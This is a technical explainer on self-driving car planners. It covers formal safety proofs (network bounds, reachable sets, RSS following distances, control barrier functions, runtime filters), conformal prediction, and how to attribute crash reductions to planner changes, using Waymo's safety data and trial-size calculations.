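How a planner arrives at a trajectory matters more when a developer makes claims about scenes that nobody has tested. A planner that slows down near white vans because they might hide something should also slow down near a skip, but one that has only learned to slow down near white vans may not. DiffusionDrive, for example, seldom hit pedestrians in Yang and colleagues' tests, mainly because its plans covered only half the distance that human drivers did. Retraining it to make more progress could remove much of that protection.

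Yang and colleagues also tested whether such findings carry over to a new city. They made seven predictions from images of Boston before computing any results for Singapore, and four were correct. The rankings of planners by planned distance and by how little their plans moved when a pedestrian didn't matter both carried over, but the exact values did not. For six planners, the second ranking had a correlation of 0.83 with how often they kept clear of pedestrians in Singapore, compared with 0.09 for the NAVSIM ranking. Counting close encounters in Boston, with no edited images, did almost as well at 0.77. With so few planners, these figures are only a rough guide.

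A developer would therefore do better to report the results of the four tests than to claim that a planner reasons. An assessor can check a claim such as "The car slowed down for pedestrians hidden behind 12 kinds of obstacle, including four absent from its training data."

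## Can a refined trajectory be proved safe?

Engineers can prove a refined trajectory safe, but only within a mathematical model of the car, its sensors and the traffic around it. They can't yet prove a whole learned planner safe, because the networks are far too large for current verification tools. Researchers therefore verify something smaller, such as a controller that follows the plan, a single trajectory, or a filter that overrides the planner when necessary. Some of these filters also stop cars that are in no danger.

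### What is the proof about?

For the car approaching a stopped truck, an engineer could try to prove three different things:

| Object of the proof | What it would show | Assumption about perception | Assumption about other road users | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network | For every image in a given range, the planned trajectory stops short of the truck | The camera's images fall within that range | None, since the proof covers only the network's output | The size of the network |
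| One trajectory, just before the car follows it | This trajectory can't lead to a collision | The car has detected everything relevant, with errors below a stated bound | They stay within stated limits, for example on how hard they brake | Finishing the calculation in a fraction of a second |
| The vehicle with a runtime filter | The car won't cause a collision, whatever the planner outputs | The same, at every moment of the drive | The same, at every moment of the drive | Having a safe fallback at every step |

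A check on a finished trajectory works the same way whether smoothing, search or RL produced it, so the refinement method needs no proof. But the check has to come last, because if ECO smooths the trajectory afterwards, the proof no longer applies to the path the car follows.

### Bounding the output of a network

Suppose a tiny network decides how hard to brake from a single number x, the speed at which the car is closing in on the vehicle ahead. It has two neurons and one output:

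h₁ = max(0, x − 2)

h₂ = max(0, x − 5)

braking = h₁ − h₂, in m/s²

The sensor reads 5 m/s and may be wrong by 1 m/s, so x lies between 4 and 6. The car must brake at 1.5 m/s² or more for every x in this range. In tests at 4, 5 and 6 m/s, it brakes at 2, 3 and 3 m/s², but tests can't cover every value in between.

The simplest proof method tracks the smallest and largest value of each neuron. Here h₁ lies between 2 and 4, and h₂ between 0 and 1, so the braking lies between 2 − 1 = 1 and 4 − 0 = 4. The lower bound is below 1.5, so the proof fails even though the network meets the requirement. The bound is too low because the calculation combined the smallest h₁, which occurs at x = 4, with the largest h₂, which occurs at x = 6.

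A better method tracks how each neuron depends on x by bounding its output between two straight lines. In this range, h₁ is exactly x − 2. The other neuron has a kink at x = 5, but its output stays between the lines x − 5 and (x − 4)/2. The braking is therefore at least (x − 2) − (x − 4)/2 = x/2 and at most (x − 2) − (x − 5) = 3. Since x is at least 4, the braking lies between 2 and 3, which proves the requirement.

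A widely used tool called CROWN computes bounds of this kind. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning*, explain that it works backwards from the output, which often gives much tighter bounds than treating each layer separately. The bounds in the example are exact, but in a large network they rarely are. Every neuron with a kink inside its input range leaves a gap between the lines and its true value, and later layers scale these gaps and add them up.

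### Following the motion with reachable sets

Even a proof that the network always brakes doesn't show that the car stops in time. For that, an engineer has to include the car's motion and compute reachable sets:

X_(k+1) = all states f(x, π(x), w) with x in X_k and w in W

Here X_k is the set of all states the car could be in at step k, π(x) is the controller's command in state x, and f is the equation of motion. W is the set of permitted disturbances w, such as gusts of wind up to a certain strength. If none of the sets X_k overlaps the truck, no permitted combination of starting state and disturbance leads to a collision.

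Nobody can compute these sets exactly for most systems that include a neural network, so the tools compute simpler shapes, such as boxes, that are certain to contain them. The proof holds if none of the boxes touches the truck. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because the car may be unsafe or the box may just be too big. Each step also starts from the previous step's oversized box, so if every step makes the box 5% wider than necessary, it is about 130 times too wide after 100 steps.

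### Verifying a small controller instead of the planner

Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) point out in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* that verification tools can handle controllers with a few hundred neurons, but planners that generate trajectories by diffusion and similar methods often have millions of parameters. In their tests, larger controllers followed a plan more closely, so the true reachable set shrank, but the computed set grew, which made safety harder to prove. For one planner with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, the computed set grew without limit even though the simulated paths stayed within bounds.

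They therefore leave the planner unverified and verify a small network that follows its plans:

1. The planner generates a trajectory, which stays fixed from then on.
2. A tracking controller, in most experiments with two layers of eight neurons, receives the differences between the robot's state and the next few points of the plan. It outputs the robot's commands.
3. A program treats 100 steps of control and motion as one long calculation. It bounds the result for every starting state in a small box and every disturbance up to a fixed size.
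4. If the bounds avoid all obstacles and end inside the goal area, the plan goes into a library.
5. In operation, the planner generates a new plan, but the robot follows the most similar plan in the library.

The robot never follows the planner's new plan directly, so the library must be large enough to contain a good match. If 5% of the planner's outputs are close enough to the new plan, a library of 60 samples has a 95% chance of containing one of them. A theorem in the paper shows this for motion without disturbances.

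Nath and colleagues tested the method on ground robots and quadcopters (drones with four rotors), not on cars, and the obstacles stood still:

| System | Motion covered | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated wheeled robot | 10 s | 101 s |
| Simulated quadcopter in two dimensions | 5 s | 123 s |
| Simulated quadcopter in three dimensions | 5 s | 2,153 s |

When the two-dimensional quadcopter directly executed 126 plans from a diffusion planner, 78.5% were safe, and the tracking controller raised this to 94.4%. With plans from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general vision-language model, only 16% of 50 trials with a simulated wheeled robot were safe, even with the controller. The verified libraries were 100% safe in both cases because a plan that fails verification never enters the library. A real wheeled robot also stayed inside its computed sets.

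One experiment shows why a proof can be worth attempting. In a million simulated flights past an obstacle, the quadcopter hit it only seven times, so a test of a few thousand flights would probably have found no collisions. The computed set overlapped the obstacle immediately. Nath and colleagues treat this overlap as certifying that a collision is possible. That claim is too strong, because an oversized set can overlap an obstacle that the quadcopter would never hit, although here the simulations confirmed that a collision was possible.

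The method isn't ready for traffic. The simplest calculation took 101 seconds, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 1.5 kilometres, and developers can't compute sets in advance for every street scene. Checking stored sets against a new arrangement of obstacles took only about 0.12 seconds, much closer to what a car needs. Shen and Chou's newer tool, DiffReach, runs on graphics processors and is fast enough to replan while a robot pushes an object or a quadcopter flies. It handled systems with up to 72 dimensions. Shen and Chou also train networks to have small reachable sets, which makes the networks easier to verify. But neither study included other road users.

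### Other cars and wrong measurements

To check a trajectory in traffic, a program needs reachable sets for the other vehicles too. Fan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator*, give every other vehicle a range of possible controls and compute the area it could occupy. The trajectory passes if

Y_0(t) ∩ Y_i(t) = ∅ for every other vehicle i and every time step t

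where Y_0(t) is the area the self-driving car could occupy at time t and Y_i(t) is the area that vehicle i could occupy.

These areas grow quickly. A car travelling at 20 m/s that may brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 2 m/s² could be anywhere in a 5-metre stretch after one second and a 44-metre stretch after three. A planner that has to avoid the whole stretch will rarely change lanes in dense traffic. Fan and colleagues warn that conservative sets lead to overly cautious driving, while precise ones take too long to compute. They speed up the calculation by training a neural network to predict the sets. But the check is not a proof unless someone also bounds that network's errors, because a predicted set could leave out a state the car can reach.

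Perception adds another source of error. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, work backwards from failures. The standard version of their method assumes that the controller knows the true state, and finds every state from which the worst disturbance leads to a failure no matter what the controller does. Lin and colleagues instead fix the controller and assume that the perception error always takes the worst value within a bound. They applied this to an aircraft that taxis by camera and to a rover. They point out that a large enough bound covers every error the system will meet, but requires more caution. For a truck whose measured position may be 2 metres off, this means keeping about 2 metres of extra distance, but no reasonable bound helps if the detector misses the truck altogether.

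### A following distance with a proof

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) uses a few formulas instead of large sets. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed it at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems. They turn five common-sense rules into mathematics, such as not hitting anyone from behind and taking care where visibility is limited. When one car follows another, the minimum safe distance is

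d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_own) − v_f² / (2·b_lead)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r is the speed of the rear car, v_f is the speed of the front car and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula describes a worst case in which the front car suddenly brakes at b_lead. The rear car accelerates at a for the whole response time and only then brakes, at b_own.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b_own is 4 m/s² and b_lead is 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs 21²/8 = 55.1 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres. The safe distance is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres, which the rear car covers in two seconds at 20 m/s.

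The proof works by induction. The car starts in a safe situation. If the gap falls below d_min, the car has to respond within ρ and then brake at b_own or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. By the definition of d_min, it can't hit the front car in the meantime. The same argument then covers the next stretch of driving. When several cars are nearby, the program computes an acceleration limit for each one and applies the strictest. *Slow Down, Move Over*, a 2023 case study, states the distance rules as formal theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars heading towards each other.

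Hasuo (2022) explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that RSS is more a way of breaking safety down into checkable conditions than a way of driving. It suits learned planners because the check needs only positions and speeds, not the network's weights.

The guarantee depends heavily on the chosen values. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, its stopping distance is 5 metres shorter, and in the worst case the rear car hits it at about 6 m/s. Assuming an unlimited b_lead would rule this out, but the safe distance would rise to 65 metres because the front car would be treated as able to stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and want regulators to set the values. They also accept that a car boxed in by others can't stop them from hitting it, so RSS is meant only to ensure that the car doesn't cause a crash.

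The engineering association IEEE covers such assumptions in its standard IEEE 2846, published in April 2022. For a set of scenarios, the standard lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' foreseeable behaviour that a safety model has to consider. IEEE (2026) reports that an amendment, 2846a, followed in May 2026 and covers more scenarios and road users. It was on sale as an approved draft, with the formal version due that summer. A companion document from April 2025, IEEE 3321, gives guidance on choosing and validating values. According to IEEE's *WG*, the working group's web page, the standard doesn't cover errors in perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the whole system. Compliance therefore shows that a developer has considered hard braking by the car in front, but not that 8 m/s² is the right limit or that the car will detect the braking. The group's eight voting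 members are all companies, including Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia, and regulators attend only occasionally, as observers.

### Filters that override the planner

A developer can use RSS as a runtime filter. Suppose the planner brakes for the stopped truck at only 1.8 m/s², slightly too little to stop in time. With the values above, the filter does nothing until the car is 13 metres from the truck and still travelling at 7.5 m/s. It then requires braking of at least 4 m/s², which prevents the crash but will startle the passengers.

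A control barrier function can step in earlier and more gently. It is a function h of the car's state x that is zero or positive in safe states. As *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) sets out, h qualifies if in every state there is some permitted control u for which

∇h(x)·(f(x) + B(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which h changes when the car applies u, where f(x) is how the state would change without control and B(x) is the effect of the control. On the right, α is an increasing function that is zero at zero, often a constant times h. So h can fall quickly while it is large, but it can't fall further once it reaches zero. Of the controls that satisfy the inequality, the filter applies the one closest to the planner's, so a car that starts in a safe state stays in one.

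For the truck, h could be d − v²/8, where d is the distance to the truck, v is the car's speed and v²/8 is the stopping distance at 4 m/s². If α(h) is 0.5·h, the inequality becomes

acceleration ≤ −4 + 2h/v

At 15 m/s and 60 metres from the truck, the filter allows any acceleration up to 0.25 m/s². It first corrects the faulty plan when the car is 20 metres away and travelling at 9 m/s. The correction is tiny at first, and the braking then increases towards 4 m/s². A real filter would also subtract a margin from d so that the car doesn't stop right at the truck's bumper.

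Finding a suitable h is harder for a real car than in this example. A car 5 metres from the truck at 15 m/s hasn't crashed yet, but it can no longer avoid crashing. *Steering with Contingencies* (2026) explains that designers therefore usually have to choose a smaller set of states that the car can stay in. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when safety conflicts with the limits of the actuators. In the example, if wet tyres can deliver only 3 m/s² and the inequality requires 4, the filter has no permitted control left. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) examines filtered systems that get stuck in an unwanted resting state or go round in circles, so that a car would stay safe but never reach its destination. Learned barrier functions can also be unsafe. When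 Nath and colleagues tested one on a simulated wheeled robot, only 46.4% of 1,000 runs stayed safe, which they attribute to training that enforces the inequality only in sampled states.

#### The fallback

All these proofs need a safe fallback at every step. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise by requiring a set of states in which the filter always has a safe action that leads to another state in the set. If the car starts inside the set, it can always fall back on that action, whatever the planner proposes. Braking is enough for a stationary obstacle on an empty road, but on a motorway a full stop may put the car in the path of a truck behind it.

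Some systems have a fallback that nobody has proved safe. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a system that checks a learned planner's proposals and calls a recovery planner if it rejects them all. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another, called CLRE, which refines a plan from several starting points and rejects any candidate that comes within 5 centimetres of another road user's predicted position. If no candidate is left, the car follows the centre of its route at its current speed, and only a separate radar check slows it for obstacles. This may work well in practice, but it isn't the kind of fallback a proof requires. Hu and colleagues say that passing their test is not a formal safety certificate, because the predictions may be wrong.

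### What filters cost in braking and progress

Bansal and colleagues measured the trade-offs of using a filter with a safety proof. The older version of their filter, Perception Simplex, uses a laser scanner and a simple geometric method that is certain to detect any obstacle above a minimum height, which depends on the obstacle's distance. From this they derive a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. If the learned planner misses an obstacle, the filter stops the car. The new version also uses the planner's lane detection, so that for obstacles in the next lane it only eases off the throttle.

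They simulated a planner that had missed a stationary obstacle, with ten runs per setting:

| System | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a crash | Obstacle in the next lane: routes finished | Average time of finished routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Older filter | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Filter with lane detection | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

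The filters prevented every crash, but the older one also stopped the car in nine of ten runs where it was in no danger. Each run ended when the car stopped, so the results don't show whether it could have driven on. In a separate test in nuPlan, the filter passed the missed obstacle to a planner, which then replanned, and the car finished 29 of 39 runs.

The gain from lane detection comes with a weaker guarantee. Bansal and colleagues prove that the filter still protects against a missed obstacle as long as the lane detection is correct. If obstacle detection and lane detection fail together, the new filter can be riskier than the old one. They count the two as independent because neither uses the other's output, but both depend on the same camera and laser scanner, so low sun or heavy rain could affect both at once. The proof also assumes working sensors and obstacles that stand still or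 move away, so it doesn't cover pedestrians stepping into the road.

CLRE shows that a filter finds no acceptable candidate more often when it considers more possible movements. In an offline check, this happened in 11.2% of situations when the filter used only each road user's most likely movement, and in 22.6% when it had to avoid every movement with a probability of at least 10%. Switching off the test raised collisions from 10 to 17 on 36 Bench2Drive routes. On the full set of 220 routes, CLRE reduced the planner VAD's collisions from 117 to 97. It also raised route completion from 55.7% to 71.5%, because it gets a stalled planner moving again. In a comparison on only 11 routes with another planner, DriveTransformer, collisions fell from 20 to 5, but route completion also fell, from 85.4% to 71.1%.

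Guan and colleagues warn that a filter can hide a planner's weaknesses and that frequent emergency braking can cause rear-end crashes. A planner that is safe only because its filter brakes every few minutes is also not much use. Guan and colleagues want researchers to report how often a filter intervenes and how this affects progress and comfort.

### Conformal prediction, a statistical guarantee

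Where a proof needs a bound on an error that nobody can derive, such as how far off a camera's distance estimate may be, conformal prediction can estimate one from data. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, explain the method. A developer measures N errors and sorts them from the smallest, z_(1), to the largest, z_(N). For a new error Z,

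P(Z ≤ z_(m)) ≥ 1 − α, where m is (N + 1)(1 − α) rounded up

With 99 measured errors and α = 0.05, m is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 1.2 metres, the next error will be at most 1.2 metres with a probability of at least 95%. This guarantee holds for any network and any distribution of errors.

The one condition is exchangeability, meaning that the old errors and the new one would be equally likely in any order. Driving can easily violate it. Successive moments of a drive are related, traffic changes with the season and the city, and a car that brakes earlier because of the bound will meet situations that the measured drives didn't contain. Nath and colleagues point out that feedback control often breaks the condition, and that versions that adapt over time guarantee the right coverage only as a long-run average.

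Even when the condition holds, the 95% is an average over all situations. If 90% of driving is by day and the bound holds 99% of the time there, it could hold only 59% of the time at night and still reach 95% overall. Geng and colleagues reduce this problem by computing separate bounds for different regions of the car's state, such as high speeds, where images may blur. They then use these bounds to compute reachable sets. On a simple simulated car and a one-tenth-scale racing car, these sets were much smaller than those from a method whose bounds depend only on time.

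Small values of α also require a lot of data. A common way to cover a whole trajectory is to divide α among its time steps. For a four-second trajectory with 40 steps and α = 0.05, a developer needs at least 799 measured drives to get any bound at all. With 799 drives, the bound at each step is the largest error measured at that step. Bounding a single error with an α of one in a million takes 999,999 measurements. Conformal prediction is therefore a good way to get a 95% or 99% bound, but it still needs huge amounts of data when failures have to be extremely rare.

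### Is a proof about a model worth anything on the road?

The main objection to all these proofs is that they hold only for their model of the world. Real crashes may come from what the model leaves out, such as a pedestrian the sensors missed, ice under the tyres, or a driver who does something not foreseeable under any standard. A proof can also give false confidence, because "proved safe" sounds much stronger than "safe if the model's assumptions hold".

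The objection is correct, but a proof still reduces what testing has to cover. For the following distance, a developer no longer needs to test every combination of speeds and gaps. The developer still has to show that the car can brake at 4 m/s² on worn tyres in the rain, that it responds within half a second, that drivers in front rarely brake harder than 8 m/s², and that the car detects them. Ordinary engineering tests can check the first two, and recorded traffic can check the third. Unlike a proof about the planner's network, a proof about a filter also still holds after the planner is retrained, as long as the filter and its sensors don't change.

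Detection is much harder to test, and opinions differ on how hard. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for one death per billion hours of driving. They estimate that once RSS rules out planning errors, about 100,000 hours of recorded data would be enough to validate the sensing, instead of a billion hours on the road. This assumes at least two sensing systems that can each detect any object and that fail independently. If fog blinds the camera and the laser scanner together, the estimate is far too low. A developer relying on it should therefore measure how often the two systems miss the same object, especially at night and in bad weather.

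## How could a fall in crashes be traced to the planner?

A developer could trace a fall in crashes to trajectory refinement by running the same fleet with refinement on and off, on otherwise similar trips. The best-known crash studies of driverless cars instead compare a whole service with human drivers. In those studies, Waymo's cars crash far less often than people do, but the comparison doesn't isolate the planner's effect. Comparing two planners by airbag crashes alone could take more than two billion miles of driving. Quicker methods exist, but each depends on an assumption that can fail.

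### Crashes with refinement switched off

For each trip i, let Y_i(on) be the number of crashes the car has with refinement on, and Y_i(off) the number it would have on the same trip with refinement off. The effect of refinement on the fleet is

effect = the sum of Y_i(off) − Y_i(on) over all trips

Statisticians call a target like this a causal estimand. A car makes each trip only once, with one version of the software, so one of the two terms can never be observed and has to be estimated.

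A comparison with human drivers uses the crashes that people would have had as its baseline, so it can't isolate the effect of refinement. Suppose people would have had 100 crashes over the fleet's miles, and the fleet had 18, or 82% fewer. With refinement off, the fleet might have had 25, 18 or 15, which would mean that refinement prevented seven crashes, made no difference, or caused three. The 82% figure is the same in all three cases because it also reflects the sensors, the maps, the remote staff, the choice of streets and the absence of drunk driving.

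"Switched off" also needs a definition. If a runtime filter stays on, it may catch some of the bad plans that refinement would have corrected, making refinement look unnecessary. If engineers tuned the controller for smooth plans, removing the smoother leaves it with plans it wasn't tuned for, and nobody would put that car on the road. A developer can get different results depending on whether they keep the rest of the system fixed or retune it. Keeping it fixed isolates the module, while retuning is closer to the choice a company faces.

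### Waymo's record against human drivers

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's taxis drove without a human driver up to January 2025. It is Waymo's own study, published in a peer-reviewed journal. The crash data came from reports that companies must file with the US road safety agency, NHTSA. The human benchmark came from police-reported crashes and state mileage figures for the same places, road types and vehicle types.

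Waymo describes the adjustments behind this benchmark on its online safety hub. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so the injury benchmark includes a correction for them. The benchmark also gives more weight to the parts of a city where Waymo drives most, and it counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A fleet's record counts each of its own cars that crashes, so comparing it with a benchmark of crashes per mile would make the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is.

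In the peer-reviewed study, injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96% below the benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Airbag crashes at junctions were 91% lower (76% to 98%). Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly lower, and none of the 11 crash types increased significantly.

The hub now covers 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026:

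| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The hub's figures imply about three serious-injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Three is a small number, but chance alone can't explain the gap. If the benchmark is exact, the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%.

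The most useful check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the crash reports and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each crash. They answered yes or maybe for only 22% of 736 crashes. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with an interval of 60% to 75%.

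### What critics dispute

Waymo wrote the main study and supplies the mileage. It replies that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation, and the IIHS result, which matches crashes differently, also shows fewer crashes. But Teoh and colleagues also had to use Waymo's mileage. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that other companies don't publish their mileage, so nobody can work out how often their cars crash.

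Quartz (2026) reports the objection that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. The benchmark partly answers this objection because it is drawn from the same areas, but it can't show how the cars would perform elsewhere. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to new locations or other companies.

The choice of human benchmark matters more than the headline percentages suggest, though it affects the size of Waymo's advantage much more than its direction. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo's hub gives 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, because IIHS used the whole urban area and Waymo weights the streets where its taxis drive. IIHS counts 0.31 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo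 in San Francisco, which is about three quarters below even the lower benchmark.

Some critics would rather compare Waymo with professional drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) did this with ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, but Waymo had then reported only about a million miles of its driverless pilot. A more recent report by Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans put Waymo's rate of crashes with death or serious injury at 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, rejects this finding. According to Miller, a third of the statistical case is one crash in which a Tesla doing 98 mph hit cars waiting at a red light, and one of those cars bumped an empty Waymo. If there were only three crashes, as this implies, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to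 4.4. Waymo says that public data on ride-hail drivers don't cover enough types of crash for a proper comparison. It cites an insurance study over 25 million miles in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent human-driven models, so newer vehicles alone don't explain its record.

The evidence is weakest on deaths. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman calculates that a fleet needs about 300 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it has at most one fatal crash per 100 million miles. At exactly that rate, a fleet would have a 5% chance (e⁻³) of driving 300 million miles without a fatal crash. One fatal crash along the way raises the requirement to about 474 million miles, and the crash at the red light killed someone. Based on the IIHS data, human drivers on comparable roads are involved in a fatal crash about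 once every 45 million miles, so they would have had about six over Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to draw conclusions about deaths.

This partly explains the public disagreement over whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers. Zipper (2026) argues in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the question is open. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that a reduction of 80% to 90% in serious crashes is too large to leave the answer in doubt. The reply is right about injuries and airbag crashes in Waymo's current areas, but Zipper's caution is justified for deaths. Neither position is evidence about the planner, because an ordinary planner with very good sensors could produce the same record as an excellent planner.

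### How many miles would two versions need?

Suppose two versions of the software each drive M miles. The old one crashes at a rate of λ per mile, and the new one crashes 20% less often. The expected numbers of crashes are λM and 0.8λM, so the expected difference is 0.2λM.

Chance can hide this difference. Counts of rare, independent events follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the expected value. The variance of the difference is therefore λM + 0.8λM = 1.8λM, and its standard deviation is √(1.8λM).

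The usual test calls a difference significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard deviations. To pass this test 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power, the expected difference has to lie another 0.84 standard deviations further out:

0.2λM = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(1.8λM)

Squaring both sides and solving for λM gives

λM = 2.80² × 1.8 / 0.2² = 353, so M = 353 / λ

Detecting a 20% fall in crashes between the old version and the new one would take about 353 crashes with the old version and 282 with the new. At the hub's rate of 0.29 airbag crashes per million miles, each version would have to drive 1.2 billion miles.

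Waymo (2026) counted 220 million miles up to March 2026, so its fleet drove about 51 million miles in the following three months. This fits the figure of over 4 million miles a week that Waymo gave in an earlier update. The next table uses that pace, with half the fleet on each version. The first two rates come from the IIHS data for 2021 to 2024 and the others from the hub:

| What the developer counts | Rate per million miles | Miles per version | Time |
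|---|---|---|---|
| All reported crashes, however minor | 7.4 | 48 million | 6 months |
| Crashes a person would report to the police | 1.28 | 276 million | 3 years |
| Crashes with any injury | 0.67 | 527 million | 5 years |
| Crashes with an airbag deployment | 0.29 | 1.2 billion | 12 years |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | 0.011 | 32 billion | 300 years |

A larger fleet would shorten these times, but a company is unlikely to leave its software unchanged for even three years. The size of the reduction matters more than the size of the fleet. Detecting a 50% reduction requires 47 crashes on the old version, while detecting a 10% reduction requires about 1,490. The comparison with human drivers could succeed early because the difference was large, but the difference between two good planners is probably much smaller.

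Crashes that the planner can't influence make the task even harder. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of its 64 driverless crashes. If refining the planner halved those 10 and didn't affect the rest, the total would fall by 8%, and detecting that would take about 1.9 billion miles per version. Counting only the crashes the car contributed to would cut this to about 235 million miles per version.

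That shortcut depends on sorting the crashes correctly from descriptions supplied by the companies. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to read such descriptions of crashes involving automated driving systems (ADS). In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other party, but the model identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only seven. The shortcut also misses crashes that other people start but a better planner would avoid.

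### Why a fall after an update proves little

The simplest study compares crash rates before and after a software update. In the IIHS data, Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes fell 33%, from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. This is weak evidence that the software improved, because the two years contain only 16 and 47 crashes, and a rough 95% interval for the change runs from a 62% fall to a 19% rise. Human drivers around San Francisco also had a quarter fewer police-reported crashes per mile in 2024, so something other than software may explain part of Waymo's fall.

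Even a fall in crashes too large to be due to chance could have causes other than the planner. A robotaxi service has many confounders, which are factors that change along with the planner and also affect crashes.

A change in routes is the most obvious alternative explanation. Waymo's injury-crash rate is 0.86 per million miles in Los Angeles and 0.56 in Phoenix. If the old version drove half its miles in each city and the new one drove 80% in Phoenix, the overall rate would fall by 13% even with identical planners. Weather can also lower the rate, because a planner released in spring drives on drier roads than the version it replaced. Crash rates are also higher late at night, and Waymo says the human mileage data don't allow its benchmark to adjust for time of day.

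Injury rates also depend on whether the automated car is carrying passengers. Among the more serious driverless crashes that Jang analysed, someone was hurt in 44% of those with people in the automated car and 14% of those with an empty one. A company that tries a new planner on empty cars first would therefore see fewer injuries per crash whatever the planner did. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between automated and human crashes. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes are down by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good reason to prefer airbag crashes when comparing planners, despite the extra miles needed.

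The effect of remote assistance is harder to separate from the planner's. A Waymo car can request information from a human agent in an unusual situation. If the company improves its agents' training in the same month as it updates the planner, both changes may prevent the same kind of crash. The federal reports don't distinguish a person who gives advice from one who controls the car, so outside researchers can't adjust for the difference.

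A release also tends to combine several updates, perhaps a new detector, new maps and a new planner, and the crash rate reflects all of them. Waymo says most of its research pools data from all its releases, because splitting the miles by release would make the results less certain. Pooling is reasonable for comparing the service with human drivers, but it removes the information needed to judge one module.

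Reported crashes sometimes fall only because the way they are counted has changed. NHTSA raised its reporting threshold for minor damage in June 2025, so a planner update that month could have seemed to prevent many small crashes. Tow counts can also mislead. Jang found 791 crashes after which only the automated car was towed and 159 after which only the other party's vehicle was, although the automated car is usually stationary when someone hits it. This is probably because operators collect any car that can't resume driving by itself. A planner that restarts more easily after a minor crash would therefore reduce tows without preventing any crashes.

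### Assigning software by lot

Random assignment deals with confounders directly. Each morning, a computer could randomly choose which cars run with refinement on and which run with it off. Over many days, both groups would get similar routes, weather, passengers and remote agents, and would also be similar in ways that nobody thought to record. The rest of the software would have to be the same in both groups.

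The method fails if the random assignment changes anything besides the planner. A dispatcher might send cars with the new version to easier streets, or remote agents might watch them more closely, so it is safest to hide the version from dispatchers and agents alike. Cars can also affect each other. For example, a car with one version might hesitate at a junction and hold up a car with the other. This should matter little while the fleet is a small part of traffic.

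Random assignment removes bias, but it hardly reduces the number of miles a trial needs. A cautious rollout that gives the new version only 10% of the miles needs about 2.5 times as many miles in total as an even split. Randomisation does make frequent events, such as minor contacts, much easier to interpret, because the groups differ only in the planner.

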